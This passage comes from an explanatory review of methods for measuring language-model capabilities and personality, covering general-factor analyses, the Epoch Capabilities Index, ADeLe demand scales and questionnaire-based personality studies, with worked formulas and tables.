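where *B* is the raw score and *c* is the score expected from guessing. On a test with four options, *c* is 0.25. Going from 50% to 55% then adds 0.29 to the transformed score, while going from 90% to 95% adds 0.77. The transformation therefore gives more weight to differences near the top, and also to differences just above the guessing rate.

The data came from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models that anyone can download. After removing models with missing results, Kearns had scores for 4,395 models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard. The models ranged from under a billion parameters to more than 140 billion. In one subtask, the model counts the objects in a list. In another, it picks the sarcastic one of two sentences, and in a third, it keeps track of objects as people swap them. All the subtasks were multiple choice.

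A plain factor analysis of the raw scores extracted five factors, one of which accounted for 72% of the shared variance and had the highest loading on 15 of the 19 subtasks. The structured capabilities model instead had three sizeable factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%.

Kearns interprets the three factors as capabilities that appear at different model sizes. The first improves even in fairly small models and loads on counting objects, looking things up in a table and working out dates. The second appears in larger models and loads on logical deduction, sarcasm and judgements about causes. The third is present mostly in the largest models and loads on tasks with several steps, such as tracking the swapped objects. None of the three resembles the broad abilities of Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which would hardly group sarcasm with formal deduction.

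The order in which the factors appear also suggests that they may partly separate easy tasks from hard ones. Tasks that models can first do at about the same size will tend to correlate whether or not they need the same ability. Testing this would require easy and hard versions of the same task. If easy and hard sarcasm questions loaded on different factors, the factors would represent difficulty more than sarcasm.

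### Do these capabilities predict new tasks?

Kearns also tested whether the capabilities predicted scores on tasks not used to estimate them. For each of the 19 subtasks, Kearns estimated capabilities from the other 18, fitted a formula to the weakest 80% of models on the remaining subtask, and used it to predict the scores of the strongest 20%. The table gives the mean squared error on the transformed scores, where lower is better.

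| Predictor | Average error, all 19 subtasks | Average error without "temporal sequences" |
|---|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.156 | 0.89 |
| Observational scaling laws | 1.473 | 0.99 |
| Size alone | 3.561 | 2.35 |

Structured capabilities had the lowest average error and beat observational scaling laws on 12 of the 19 subtasks. However, the difference between the two was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.637), so the experiment gives little reason to prefer either. About 70% of the difference came from one subtask that both methods predicted very badly, "temporal sequences", which asks when somebody could have gone somewhere, given where witnesses saw them during the day.

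Model size alone gave the worst predictions on all 19 subtasks. One of the methods that beat it used five principal components, the first of which Kearns regards as a stand-in for size. If that component contained only information about size, it should have predicted a new task no better than size did. The other four components may have helped, but the advantage is large enough that the first is unlikely to be only a stand-in for size.

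### Does the general factor stand in for size?

Kearns concludes that including size shows the dominant factor to be "illusory", and that Ilić and Gignac's general factor is best explained as a proxy for model scale. The results support a weaker conclusion, because Kearns also changed the scale of the scores, and the dominant factor split after that change, before size was included.

| Analysis | Share of shared variance, largest factors | *R*² of each factor with size |
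|---|---|---|
| Raw scores, size left out | 72%, 16% | 0.47, 0.42 |
| Transformed scores, size left out | 41%, 37%, 14% | 0.53, 0.37, 0.39 |
| Transformed scores, size included | 41%, 36%, 14% | 0.38, 0.55, 0.42 |

Adding size to the transformed scores hardly changed the split. The factors that replaced the dominant one were related to size about as strongly as it was. If an *R*² of 0.47 is reason to call a factor a proxy for size, the second factor in the last row, with an *R*² of 0.55, is at least as much of a proxy.

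A general factor can still exist when an analysis finds several factors. Kearns allowed the factors to correlate, and correlated factors can have a general factor above them, as broad human abilities do. The choice of rotation can also affect whether 72% of the shared variance appears in one factor or is spread over two.

A more direct test is to remove the effect of size from the scores and see how much correlation remains. Kearns did this before fitting the factor models. The average correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. The first eigenvalue, which is the variance of the largest component when each of the 19 subtasks has a variance of 1, fell from 11.70 to 9.34, or from 62% of the total variance to 49%. The largest component therefore kept about four fifths of its variance.

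Simple arithmetic also shows that size alone can't explain the correlations between subtasks. If size were the only thing two subtasks had in common, and it explained half the variance in each, they would correlate at 0.5. To produce an average correlation of 0.64, size would have to explain roughly 64% of the variance in a typical subtask. In Kearns's data it explained at most 52%, for a task about humorous misspellings of names, and only 12% for one about who is telling the truth.

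Measures of fit do not settle the matter either. With transformed scores, leaving size out gave a better comparative fit index (0.984 against 0.978), while including it gave a better Akaike information criterion, which rewards accuracy and penalises extra parameters. The second result means that knowing a model's size helps to predict its scores, but we would expect that even if larger models scored higher because they had more of a real general ability. Good schooling improves children's arithmetic, but that does not make arithmetic only a proxy for schooling. Similarly, the structured capabilities model itself treats size as an influence on capabilities, which is no reason to doubt that the capabilities are real.

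However, the general factor that remains after controlling for size need not reflect a general ability. Kearns measured size by the number of parameters, and two models with 8 billion parameters may have trained on very different amounts of text. Ilić and Gignac also found that many models on the leaderboard are modified copies of a few others. Hundreds of copies of one well-trained model would do better than expected for their size on almost every subtask, and this alone would keep the correlations high. Size therefore explains part of the general factor in these data, and shared ancestry and better training data may explain much of the rest.

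### One number for every benchmark

The Epoch Capabilities Index assumes a general factor exists and is meant to measure it over many years. This is difficult because benchmarks go out of date. A test that separated models in 2021 may be so easy now that every current model gets nearly full marks, and a current test would have been too hard for all the models of 2021.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solved this by placing models and benchmarks on one scale. They assumed that

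score = *σ*(*α*(*C* − *D*))

where *C* is the model's capability (not its compute), *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, *α* is its slope and *σ*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)). This is the curve that Paquin and Jain used for single questions, applied to whole benchmarks. On an imaginary benchmark with *D* = 2 and *α* = 3, GPT-4, with a capability of 1.60, should score 23%, and GPT-5, with 2.65, should score 88%.

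Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible combinations. Shared benchmarks link the models, as when one model was tested on an old benchmark and an intermediate one, and another on the intermediate one and a new one. The formula would fit equally well if all the numbers were shifted or stretched together, so the team fixed the scale by giving the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI publishes the index on a different scale, where GPT-5 scores about 150.

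The index predicts a fair amount. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula's average *R*² was 0.81. The team also compared the index with time horizons, which measure a model's ability by how long the tasks it can do take people. A linear fit from the index to the logarithm of the time horizon had an *R*² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data.

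But this success is not evidence that general capability is one thing, because the formula assumes that it is. Ho and colleagues write that a single number "of course" cannot capture everything, and that they chose it for simplicity. The formula's errors also form a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on images, which fits Burnham's "Claudiness". According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-6 Astra topped the index in September 2026 with 166 points and led on mathematics benchmarks, but not on software engineering, so the ranking would have misled someone choosing a model to write programs.

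The size of a step on the index also depends on the formula. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, in a roughly straight line. The assumed S-curve determines how much capability a rise from 88% to 95% represents compared with a rise from 50% to 57%, and therefore whether improvement looks steady. The choice of curve affects the order of the models much less. Kearns's dominant factor split after a similar change of scale, so it would be unwise to rely much on the exact number of factors or the exact distance between two models.

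### What counts as scale?

The index uses no information about size, compute or release dates, so researchers can compare it with each of them. Epoch AI combined the index with data on training compute and found that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold each year, which would be a factor of 36 over two years. Training compute is therefore a poor guide to a model's capability unless one also knows when and how well the model was trained.

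Anthropic's recent figures also show that the size of a model's final training run has become a poor guide to what the model can do. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any further training. Kaplan credits the growth in capabilities mainly to algorithmic progress, meaning better methods for getting results out of the same compute. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Compute still matters a great deal for research, because developers need it to run experiments and generate training data.

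Pretraining loss cannot stand in for general capability either, though it might seem a better measure of scale because it reflects good methods as well as large amounts of compute. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's post, gives the losses alongside scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index.

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index |
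|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

The two companies measure loss on different texts, so losses are comparable only within a company. The three Claude models had almost the same loss but differed by more than 10 points on the index. OpenAI's o3 had a worse loss than GPT-4.5 but scored 12 points higher. Much of the difference comes from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for solving problems. Pretraining loss, by definition, does not cover this stage. Epoch AI reports that the best scores on its index have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, which rely heavily on reinforcement learning, compared with 6 points a year for models without it.

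Loss and capability can also change at different rates. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Capability indices have not sped up nearly as much. A given drop in loss may now bring less capability than it used to, or equal steps on the index may not represent equal improvements. The second possibility is hard to rule out while the S-curve is an assumption.

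The proxy explanation requires a measure of scale that doesn't depend on the models' scores. Parameter count, training compute and pretraining loss all qualify, though models that are equal on any one of these can still differ in general capability. The general factor may instead stand for *effective* scale, which counts good methods and reinforcement learning as well as compute. But using effective scale to explain the scores is nearly circular, because researchers estimate effective compute from the scores, as Ruan and colleagues did with their Llama-2 equivalents.

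So the general factor is distinct from size, but that doesn't show that it is an ability. Reinforcement learning makes Thomson's explanation harder to dismiss. According to 机器之心, Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, each a practice task with its own rewards. If each environment improved a few small skills, and benchmarks drew on overlapping sets of those skills, the index would rise much as it would if one general ability had improved.

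Developers could test whether the general factor reflects one shared ability or many overlapping skills by training copies of the same model on different groups of environments, such as coding for one and medical questions for another. If there is one shared ability, both copies should improve on nearly every benchmark, including those far from what they practised. If there are overlapping skills, each copy should improve mainly on benchmarks that need the skills it practised. If both copies improved broadly, the general factor would both predict and explain a model's results, whether or not it worked like g in people.

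## Ability scales defined in advance

Factor analysis cannot find an ability that every model in the table has to the same degree. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the abilities first and rating how much of each one a task requires. They can then estimate a model's abilities from the ratings of the tasks it passes and fails, without comparing it with other models.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues developed a system of this kind called ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". They used it to estimate the abilities of 15 language models and to predict which questions each model would get right. They described it in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), and *Nature* published the work in 2026.

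### Rating what a question requires

ADeLe starts from 18 scoring rubrics. Each covers one kind of demand and describes levels from 0 (none) to 5 (very high), with three example questions per level.

- Eleven rubrics cover cognitive abilities: attention, verbal comprehension, verbal expression, abstraction, three kinds of metacognition, modelling other minds, and logical, quantitative and spatial reasoning.
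- Five cover knowledge of the natural, applied, formal and social sciences and of everyday life.
- Two cover features that make a question harder without calling for more ability or knowledge. Atypicality is how unlikely it is that the question has appeared on the internet or in textbooks. Volume reflects how long a competent person would need. Ten simple sums in one question make a mistake more likely, although none of the sums is harder.

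Zhou and colleagues also record how hard it is to guess the answer. For a question with four options, this "unguessability" is 75%.

The same question can rate high on one scale and zero on another. In a well-known psychological test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. The test-taker must keep track of what Sally believes to say where she will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this question might rate 4 for modelling other minds but 0 for quantitative reasoning.

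A rule of thumb is meant to make the levels comparable across scales. About one person in 10^(*l* − 1) should be able to answer a question at level *l*, which means one in ten at level 2, one in a hundred at level 3 and one in ten thousand at level 5. The Sally and Anne example fits this rule badly, because it is at level 4, which should mean one person in a thousand, yet most five-year-olds pass the test. A post by one of the co-authors, *recent progress on the science of evaluations*, lists better calibration against human populations as future work.

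The team collected 16,108 text questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. GPT-4o rated every question on every rubric, which gave 289,944 ratings. To check the ratings, five authors rated a sample of 900 questions and discussed their larger disagreements until they reached a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with the consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect and 0.7 is conventionally good. This shows that the rubrics can be applied consistently, but people who had not helped to develop them might read them differently. Some disagreements were odd, such as one over a question about the results of fertilisation, which the human consensus rated 0 for applied science and GPT-4o rated 4.

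### Reading an ability from a curve

To measure a model's ability on one scale, researchers plot its success rate at each demand level. A question rated 2 for logical reasoning may be hard for another reason, such as requiring graduate-level chemistry, so the researchers include only questions rated no higher on any other scale.

For Llama 3.1 405B, this left 3,785 questions on the natural sciences scale. The team fitted an S-shaped curve to the success rates and found that the model had a 50% chance of success at level 4.3. A model with an ability of 4.3 should get more than half of the questions at level 4 right, though not necessarily all of them, and fewer than half at level 5.

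The model's average score on these questions was 62%. Zhou and colleagues point out that repeating the level 5 questions many times would bring the average below 40%. The ability score would stay at 4.3, because the success rate at each level would not change. This is an advantage over an ordinary benchmark score, which depends on how many hard questions the designers included.

Ability estimates above level 5 are less certain because they depend partly on an assumption. On some scales, the best models still answered more than half of the level 5 questions correctly, so the team had to extend these models' curves beyond the data. To do this, they assumed that success falls to zero at a hypothetical level 20.

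In the models' ability profiles, knowledge depended mostly on model size. Models trained to reason at length before answering did better at logic, mathematics and picking out relevant information. They also did better at modelling other minds, even with only 7 billion parameters, though only about 300 questions tested this.

### From ratings to a predicted chance of success

With a model's abilities and a question's ratings, one can predict whether the model will answer correctly. Zhou and colleagues give a formula for this in the supplement to the *Nature* paper. For each of the 18 scales, it turns the difference between the model's ability and the question's demand into a chance of success, using *σ*, the same S-shaped curve as in the Epoch Capabilities Index. It then combines these 18 chances, *σ*₁ to *σ*₁₈, with *g*, the chance of guessing the answer:

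*S* = [(*σ*₁^*r* + … + *σ*₁₈^*r* + *g*^*r*) / 19]^(1/*r*)

If *r* is 1, this is an ordinary average. Lower values of *r* give more weight to the scales on which the model is likely to fail. Of the values the team tried, 0.25 best separated successes from failures.

One of the questions is about a 58-year-old man and requires a lot of medical knowledge, which counts as applied science. The table gives the question's ratings and the chances for an imaginary model with an ability of 4 on every scale.

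| Demand level | Scales | Chance on each scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Abstraction, other minds, spatial reasoning, everyday knowledge, social sciences | 98% |
| 1 | Verbal expression, knowing what one knows | 95% |
| 2 | Attention, finding relevant information, critical thinking, quantitative reasoning, formal sciences, volume | 88% |
| 3 | Verbal comprehension, logical reasoning, atypicality | 73% |
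| 4 | Natural sciences | 50% |
| 5 | Applied sciences | 27% |

Suppose the answer is impossible to guess, so *g* is 0. With *r* at 0.25, we take the fourth root of each chance and add them up, which gives 17.10. Dividing by 19 gives 0.900, and raising this to the fourth power gives a predicted chance of success of 66%.

That prediction looks too high. If the question requires all of these abilities, the model's chance of success should not exceed the 27% it has on applied science. Lowering its ability in applied science from 4 to 2 would cut the chance on that scale to 5%, but the overall prediction would fall only to 62%. Yet in explaining the idea behind ADeLe, Zhou and colleagues predict that a model with an ability of 2 on a scale will fail a task that demands 4, however good its other abilities are. The formula is easy to follow, but it doesn't capture this idea well.

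For their main results, the team instead trained a separate random forest for each of the 15 models, using only the 18 demand levels and unguessability as inputs. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts questions by rules such as whether the demand for applied science is above 3. Because each forest learns from one model's past successes and failures, it can learn that one very high demand is enough to make that model fail.

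### How good are the predictions?

The team measured the predictor's accuracy with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that the predictor gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question that a model answered correctly than to a randomly chosen question that it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1.

They compared the random forest with two predictors that used the text of the questions. One averaged the word embeddings in each question, which are lists of numbers representing the meanings of words. The other was Llama 3.1 8B, finetuned to predict success from the full text. They ran three increasingly hard tests, using new questions from familiar tasks, questions from tasks left out of training, and questions from entire benchmarks left out of training. The table shows averages over the 15 models,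 with more weight on the more accurate ones.

| Predictor | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks | Unfamiliar benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels rated by GPT-4o | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Finetuned Llama 3.1 8B | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Word embeddings | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |
| Demand levels rated by Llama 3.1 8B | 0.803 | 0.764 | 0.714 |

On familiar tasks, finetuning did as well as the demand levels rated by GPT-4o. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the demand levels were clearly better, while embeddings did slightly worse than guessing. We would expect this if the text-based predictors had learned features of particular benchmarks that were useless elsewhere.

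The last row, from a separate test in the supplement, gives a fairer comparison. GPT-4o rated the demand levels in the first row, and it is far more capable than Llama 3.1 8B. When a version of Llama 3.1 8B did the rating instead, finetuning was better on familiar and unfamiliar tasks, and the demand levels were better only on unfamiliar benchmarks. Part of ADeLe's advantage therefore comes from the quality of the rater rather than from the scales.

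The co-author's post, *recent progress on the science of evaluations*, calls the gain in AUROC over finetuning modest and emphasizes calibration more, which is how closely predicted chances match actual success rates. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the predictions from demand levels were off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for finetuning. This difference matters because someone deciding whether to trust a model with a task needs to know its actual chance of success. Training also took only about four seconds per model once the ratings existed, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for finetuning.

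Predictions for reasoning models were less robust. For GPT-4o, AUROC fell from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on unfamiliar benchmarks. For OpenAI's o1, it fell from 0.85 to 0.71, and finetuning scored 0.70 on the same benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute much of o1's decline to a shortage of very hard questions, which left the forest few failures to learn from.

In a summary on Microsoft's website, the ADeLe Team says that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. That figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks, which is not the percentage of predictions that are correct. On unfamiliar tasks, GPT-4o's AUROC was 0.85.

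### What benchmarks turn out to measure

The ratings can also show whether a benchmark measures what its designers say it does. Its questions should cover a wide range of levels on the scales it is meant to measure and demand little on the others. The ADeLe Team reports a validity percentage for 14 benchmarks. This is the number of scales that the designers say a benchmark measures and that it does measure, divided by the number that meet at least one of those conditions. SciBench, a set of university science problems, scored highest, at 40%. Nine benchmarks scored zero, including LiveBench's reasoning questions and a benchmark made from the law school admission test.

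A benchmark can get zero even if its questions require the ability. TimeQA and TempReason ask about the order of events, but their questions cover such a narrow range of demands that they can't show how much harder a question a model could handle. Other benchmarks depend too much on abilities they aren't meant to test. The civil service examination questions are supposed to test logical reasoning, but a model also needs considerable ability on nearly all the other scales to answer them.

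Such mismatches help explain why researchers disagree about whether models can reason. In the supplement, Zhou and colleagues rated further benchmarks cited on either side of this debate. GSM8K, on which current models get nearly everything right, contains school mathematics problems that require little reasoning. GPQA Diamond is harder than the full set of GPQA science questions mainly because it requires more knowledge, though it requires slightly less reasoning. A high score on either is therefore weak evidence of advanced reasoning.

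OlymMATH, a set of olympiad-style problems, has an easy and a hard version, with typical ratings for reasoning demands of about 3 and 4. A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek scored 61.8% on the easy version and 13.3% on the hard one. The team explains that the model's ability lies near these levels, where its success rate falls fastest. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because under the curve in their formula, one extra level would reduce 62% only to about 37%. Either this model's curve is much steeper or other demands contributed, such as metacognition, whose ratings also rose.

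The choice of scales can settle part of the argument by definition. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper, reported that reasoning models failed at puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi once there were enough discs to move. Zhou and colleagues reply that extra discs mostly increase volume, while the reasoning demands stay between about 2 and 4. But keeping a long plan free of mistakes could reasonably count as part of reasoning. Whether we called this demand "volume" or "sustained reasoning" would not affect how well a predictor worked, but it would affect whether we concluded that the models had failed at reasoning.

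### Does the choice of scales matter?

The ADeLe Team says the initial choice of taxonomy (the list of abilities) is "not that relevant" as long as researchers then test how well it predicts and select the most useful scales. In the most direct tests of this claim, reported in the supplement, the team had GPT-4o rate the same questions in other ways and trained random forests on those ratings.

One alternative was Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to classify questions by six levels of thinking, from recalling facts to evaluating ideas. Another, by Miller and Tang, sorts uses of language models into six categories, such as summarising and technical help. The simplest was a single GPT-4o rating of each item's difficulty, from 1 to 5.

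| Ratings | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks | Unfamiliar benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADeLe | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
| Bloom and difficulty | 0.765 | 0.748 | 0.706 |
| Miller and Tang, and difficulty | 0.757 | 0.723 | 0.711 |
| Difficulty alone | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |
| Bloom alone | 0.659 | 0.618 | 0.582 |
| Miller and Tang alone | 0.659 | 0.594 | 0.558 |

(The supplement seems to have swapped the captions for the last two columns. The order here follows the ADeLe scores it gives for comparison.)

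So the choice of taxonomy can clearly matter. Bloom's levels and Miller and Tang's categories predicted worse than one crude question about difficulty. But neither was designed to describe what makes a question hard for a model, and both provide much less information than ADeLe's 19 numbers. These tests don't show whether another broad set of scales, such as one based directly on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, would do as well as ADeLe.

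The exact divisions between abilities seem unimportant for prediction. Zhou and colleagues found that six of the 19 numbers gave an AUROC of 0.811 on familiar tasks and 0.742 on unfamiliar benchmarks, almost as good as the full set. Merging related scales into 11 broader ones also made little difference. Atypicality, volume and unguessability alone gave an AUROC of 0.742 on familiar tasks, so a good part of the predictable variation has little to do with any particular ability.

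Which scales were most useful depended on the models. Logical reasoning was the second most important of the 19 numbers for Llama models but did not make the top ten for DeepSeek's. A scale that adds little for one family may be valuable for another, which is a reason to begin with a long list. Testing can show that a scale on the list is useless, but it cannot add one that nobody thought to include. A fair test of the ADeLe Team's claim would have separate groups write equally long lists of scales, then compare how well each list predicts the same models' performance on the same questions.

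### Do the scales require models to resemble people?

The cognitive scales measure abilities that resemble human ones, but Zhou and colleagues adapted them from a list that draws on research into animals and AI as well as human psychology. They consider working memory and processing speed uninformative about AI systems, though both are standard parts of human intelligence tests.

But the ratings describe what a question requires, not how a model answers it. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), which reuses the rubrics, defines a question's demands as the requirements that "a fully competent solver must satisfy" to answer correctly, and that solver could be a person or a machine. A high rating for logical reasoning would predict failure equally well whether a model applied rules, compared the question with similar puzzles, or did something no human does. ADeLe also doesn't require abilities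 to correlate across models as they do across people, because it estimates each ability separately.

The method assumes that questions with higher ratings are harder for the model. In the supplement, Zhou and colleagues tested this for each scale, using the questions on which that demand was rated at least as high as every other. Higher ratings went with lower success on 17 of the 18 scales, the exception being spatial reasoning. The team attributes the exception to a shortage of suitable questions, but until someone repeats the test with more of them, there is little reason to trust a spatial ability score for these models.

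Good predictions also don't show that the scales explain anything. Zhou and colleagues say their method allows causal explanation because it can identify which ability falls short of a question's demands, but they did not raise or lower any ability inside a model. A more practical test would be to write pairs of questions that differ on only one scale. If a model with low logical ability failed when only the logical demand rose, but not when only the demand for knowledge rose, "insufficient logical ability" would be a much better explanation of its failures, even if the model did not reason as people do.

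### What the ratings can miss

Because people wrote the rubrics, the scales may leave out things that are hard only for machines. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a model may answer two wordings of a question differently, even though both wordings would normally get the same ratings. Two of the oldest models they tested, Babbage-002 and Davinci-002, often repeated the question instead of answering it, and no rubric covers that.

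According to *recent progress on the science of evaluations*, ADeLe assumes that there is a universal set of cognitive abilities, that the existing literature covers it well, and that superhuman systems will not have "very alien capabilities". But the literature could miss abilities that people have never needed and so may have no word for. Researchers could look for missing scales by examining the predictor's mistakes. If many models failed the same questions despite the questions' low demand ratings, those questions might share a demand that the existing scales don't measure.

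Using language models as raters could introduce another bias, particularly when GPT-4o rates questions that it also answers. The team's checks are fairly reassuring. When DeepSeek-V3 did the rating, GPT-4o was still the most predictable model, and the results were almost as good overall. In the sample that people also rated, GPT-4o's disagreements with them had little connection to its failures on the questions. But the team had removed questions on which two AI graders disagreed about whether GPT-4o's answer was right, which may have made GPT-4o look more predictable than it is.

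The demands are also correlated, so the 18 ability scores in a profile are not independent. Questions that require a lot of abstraction usually require a lot of logic and metacognition too. The filter for the ability curves removes questions that rate higher on another demand but keeps those that rate equally high. If the hardest logic questions also required advanced mathematics, a model that lacked the mathematics would get a low score for logic. The original paper recommends adding "purer" questions with high ratings on only a few scales.

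The published profiles are now old. The most accurate model in the study, a version of o1 from December 2024, already answered 84% of the questions correctly. The ADeLe Team notes that much more powerful models have appeared since and has asked other researchers to help develop new versions. In its summary for Microsoft, the team mentions that GPT-5 improved on standard models in logic, mathematics and interpreting what users want, but gives no ability profile for it.

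Profiling the models of 2026 would require harder questions and higher levels. Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of rubrics that would divide everything now rated 5 into levels from 5 to 10 and above. But by their rule of thumb, only about one person in a billion, or roughly eight people alive today, could answer a question at level 10. Nobody could check such a rating by testing humans.

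## Personality and values measured by questionnaire

A personality questionnaire asks people how strongly they agree with statements such as "I worry about things", and it has no right answers. Researchers have given many such questionnaires to language models and reported that the models are agreeable, conscientious or, in a few cases, psychopathic. The meaning of these scores depends on two assumptions that hold reasonably well for people.

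### What a questionnaire assumes

One assumption is that answers vary together in a known pattern. The Big Five, the most popular way of describing personality, consists of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. People who call themselves inventive should also tend to agree with other statements about openness. Sühr and colleagues cite a human sample in which the statement about being inventive loaded 0.60 on openness and no more than 0.22 on any other trait. Openness therefore accounted for 0.60², or 36%, of the variance in people's answers to that statement.

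The other assumption is that scores relate to behaviour, since otherwise there would be little point in collecting them. People who score higher on conscientiousness, for instance, should meet more of their deadlines.

Even a questionnaire that works for one group may not work for another. Psychologists therefore check for measurement invariance, which means that people with the same level of the trait give the same answers, apart from chance, whichever group they belong to. A simple formula for the answer *x* to one statement shows what can go wrong:

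*x* = *α* + *λξ* + *e*

Here *ξ* is the level of the trait, *λ* is the statement's loading, *α* is the answer of someone with an average level, and *e* is error. Suppose *α* is 3 and *λ* is 0.6 in people. Someone two standard deviations above average should answer 4.2. In a group with the same *α* but a *λ* of 0.1, someone with the same level would answer 3.2, and a psychologist using the human loading would place them a third of a standard deviation above average. A difference in *α* would also distort the comparison by making everyone in one group look higher or lower on the trait than they are.

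Two weaker forms of invariance are configural invariance, which requires only that the same statements belong together in both groups, and metric invariance, which also requires equal loadings. All forms of invariance concern comparisons between groups, so a questionnaire that failed the test between people and models could still measure something in models, but nobody could read the scores on the human scale.

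### Cognitive phantoms

Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, were among the first to check whether models' answers had the human pattern. They used the HEXACO-60, which has ten statements for each of six traits, similar to the Big Five plus honesty-humility, and the Dark Side of Humanity Scale, which measures four unpleasant traits, including sadistic cruelty. They collected responses from 365 people in the UK and about 400 sets of responses from each of three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. To get different answers from the same model, they varied its temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is.

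The human respondents' answers to the HEXACO-60 matched the theory only roughly. A confirmatory factor analysis gave a comparative fit index of 0.75, well below the usual minimum of 0.90. But in an exploratory factor analysis, which doesn't specify the factors in advance, most statements grouped as the theory predicts, although there were seven factors instead of six.

The models' answers were much worse. The confirmatory analysis produced impossible correlations, above 1, for GPT-3.5 Turbo and no solution for GPT-4. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some statements every time, so factor analysis of its answers was impossible. On the dark traits, none of the models' answers were suitable for factor analysis. Exploratory analysis of the HEXACO-60 found factors in GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, but most made no sense. The first consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored statements (those where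 agreement counts against the trait) from different traits.

Average scores would have hidden all this. GPT-3.5 Turbo's average score for sadistic cruelty was higher than people's, but its honesty-humility scores rose with its scores on all four dark traits (correlations of about 0.4), whereas in people they fell (−0.33 to −0.57). GPT-4's correlations were negative, as in people, so someone who checked only those might have concluded that the questionnaires worked for GPT-4.

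*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) objects to judging models this way, because even human data often fail these tests. The people in the study also fit poorly, which supports that objection, though their answers at least had a recognisable structure. A more serious problem with the design is that giving GPT-4 a questionnaire 400 times resembles giving it to one person 400 times, and most of the variation in one person's answers would be noise. Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be more like an individual than a population, but they think the correlations between traits should still have matched the theory. That doesn't follow, because, as Molenaar argued, correlations found across people need not hold within any one person. The study shows that repeated answers from one model lack the human structure, but it can't show whether different models differ in personality.

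### Do later models answer differently?

In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to 56 models, including GPT-5.4 and recent versions of Claude. They treated each model as one respondent and compared the models' answers with those of 20,993 people.

The analysis relies on reverse-scored statements. A worrier should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool". Someone who tends to choose high numbers will agree with both. If *F* is the average answer to ordinary statements and *R* the average answer to reversed ones, on a scale from 1 to 5, then

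trait = 3 + (*F* − *R*) / 2

bias = (*F* + *R*) / 2 − 3

A person who averages 4 on the ordinary statements and 2 on the reversed ones has a trait score of 4 and a bias of 0. A model that averages 4 on both has a trait score of 3, the midpoint of the scale, and a bias of 1.

For neuroticism, *F* and *R* correlated at −0.82 across people and +0.68 across models. Under the team's assumptions, bias accounted for 9% of the differences between people but 84% of those between models. Across all five traits, the figures were 9–16% for people and 81–90% for models. The models clustered near the middle of every trait scale, where a respondent who ignored the statements would also end up. This weakens the alternative explanation that the models had very similar personalities, which would leave little besides bias to tell them apart.

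Biased answers can make a questionnaire look reliable. The usual measure of reliability, Cronbach's alpha, is high when answers to different statements rise and fall together, and 0.7 is conventionally acceptable. On questionnaires and tasks with few or no reversed items, the models' alphas reached 0.85 to 0.96. When about half the items were reversed, consistency fell to around zero.

More capable models are less biased. The average bias across the personality questionnaire and a set of risk measures was 0.48 for the 46 open-weight models and 0.23 for the ten proprietary ones. On agreeableness and conscientiousness, the proprietary models were about as biased as the typical person. The figure of 81–90% therefore applies mostly to open-weight models with at most 70 billion parameters, and ten proprietary models are too few for a separate estimate.

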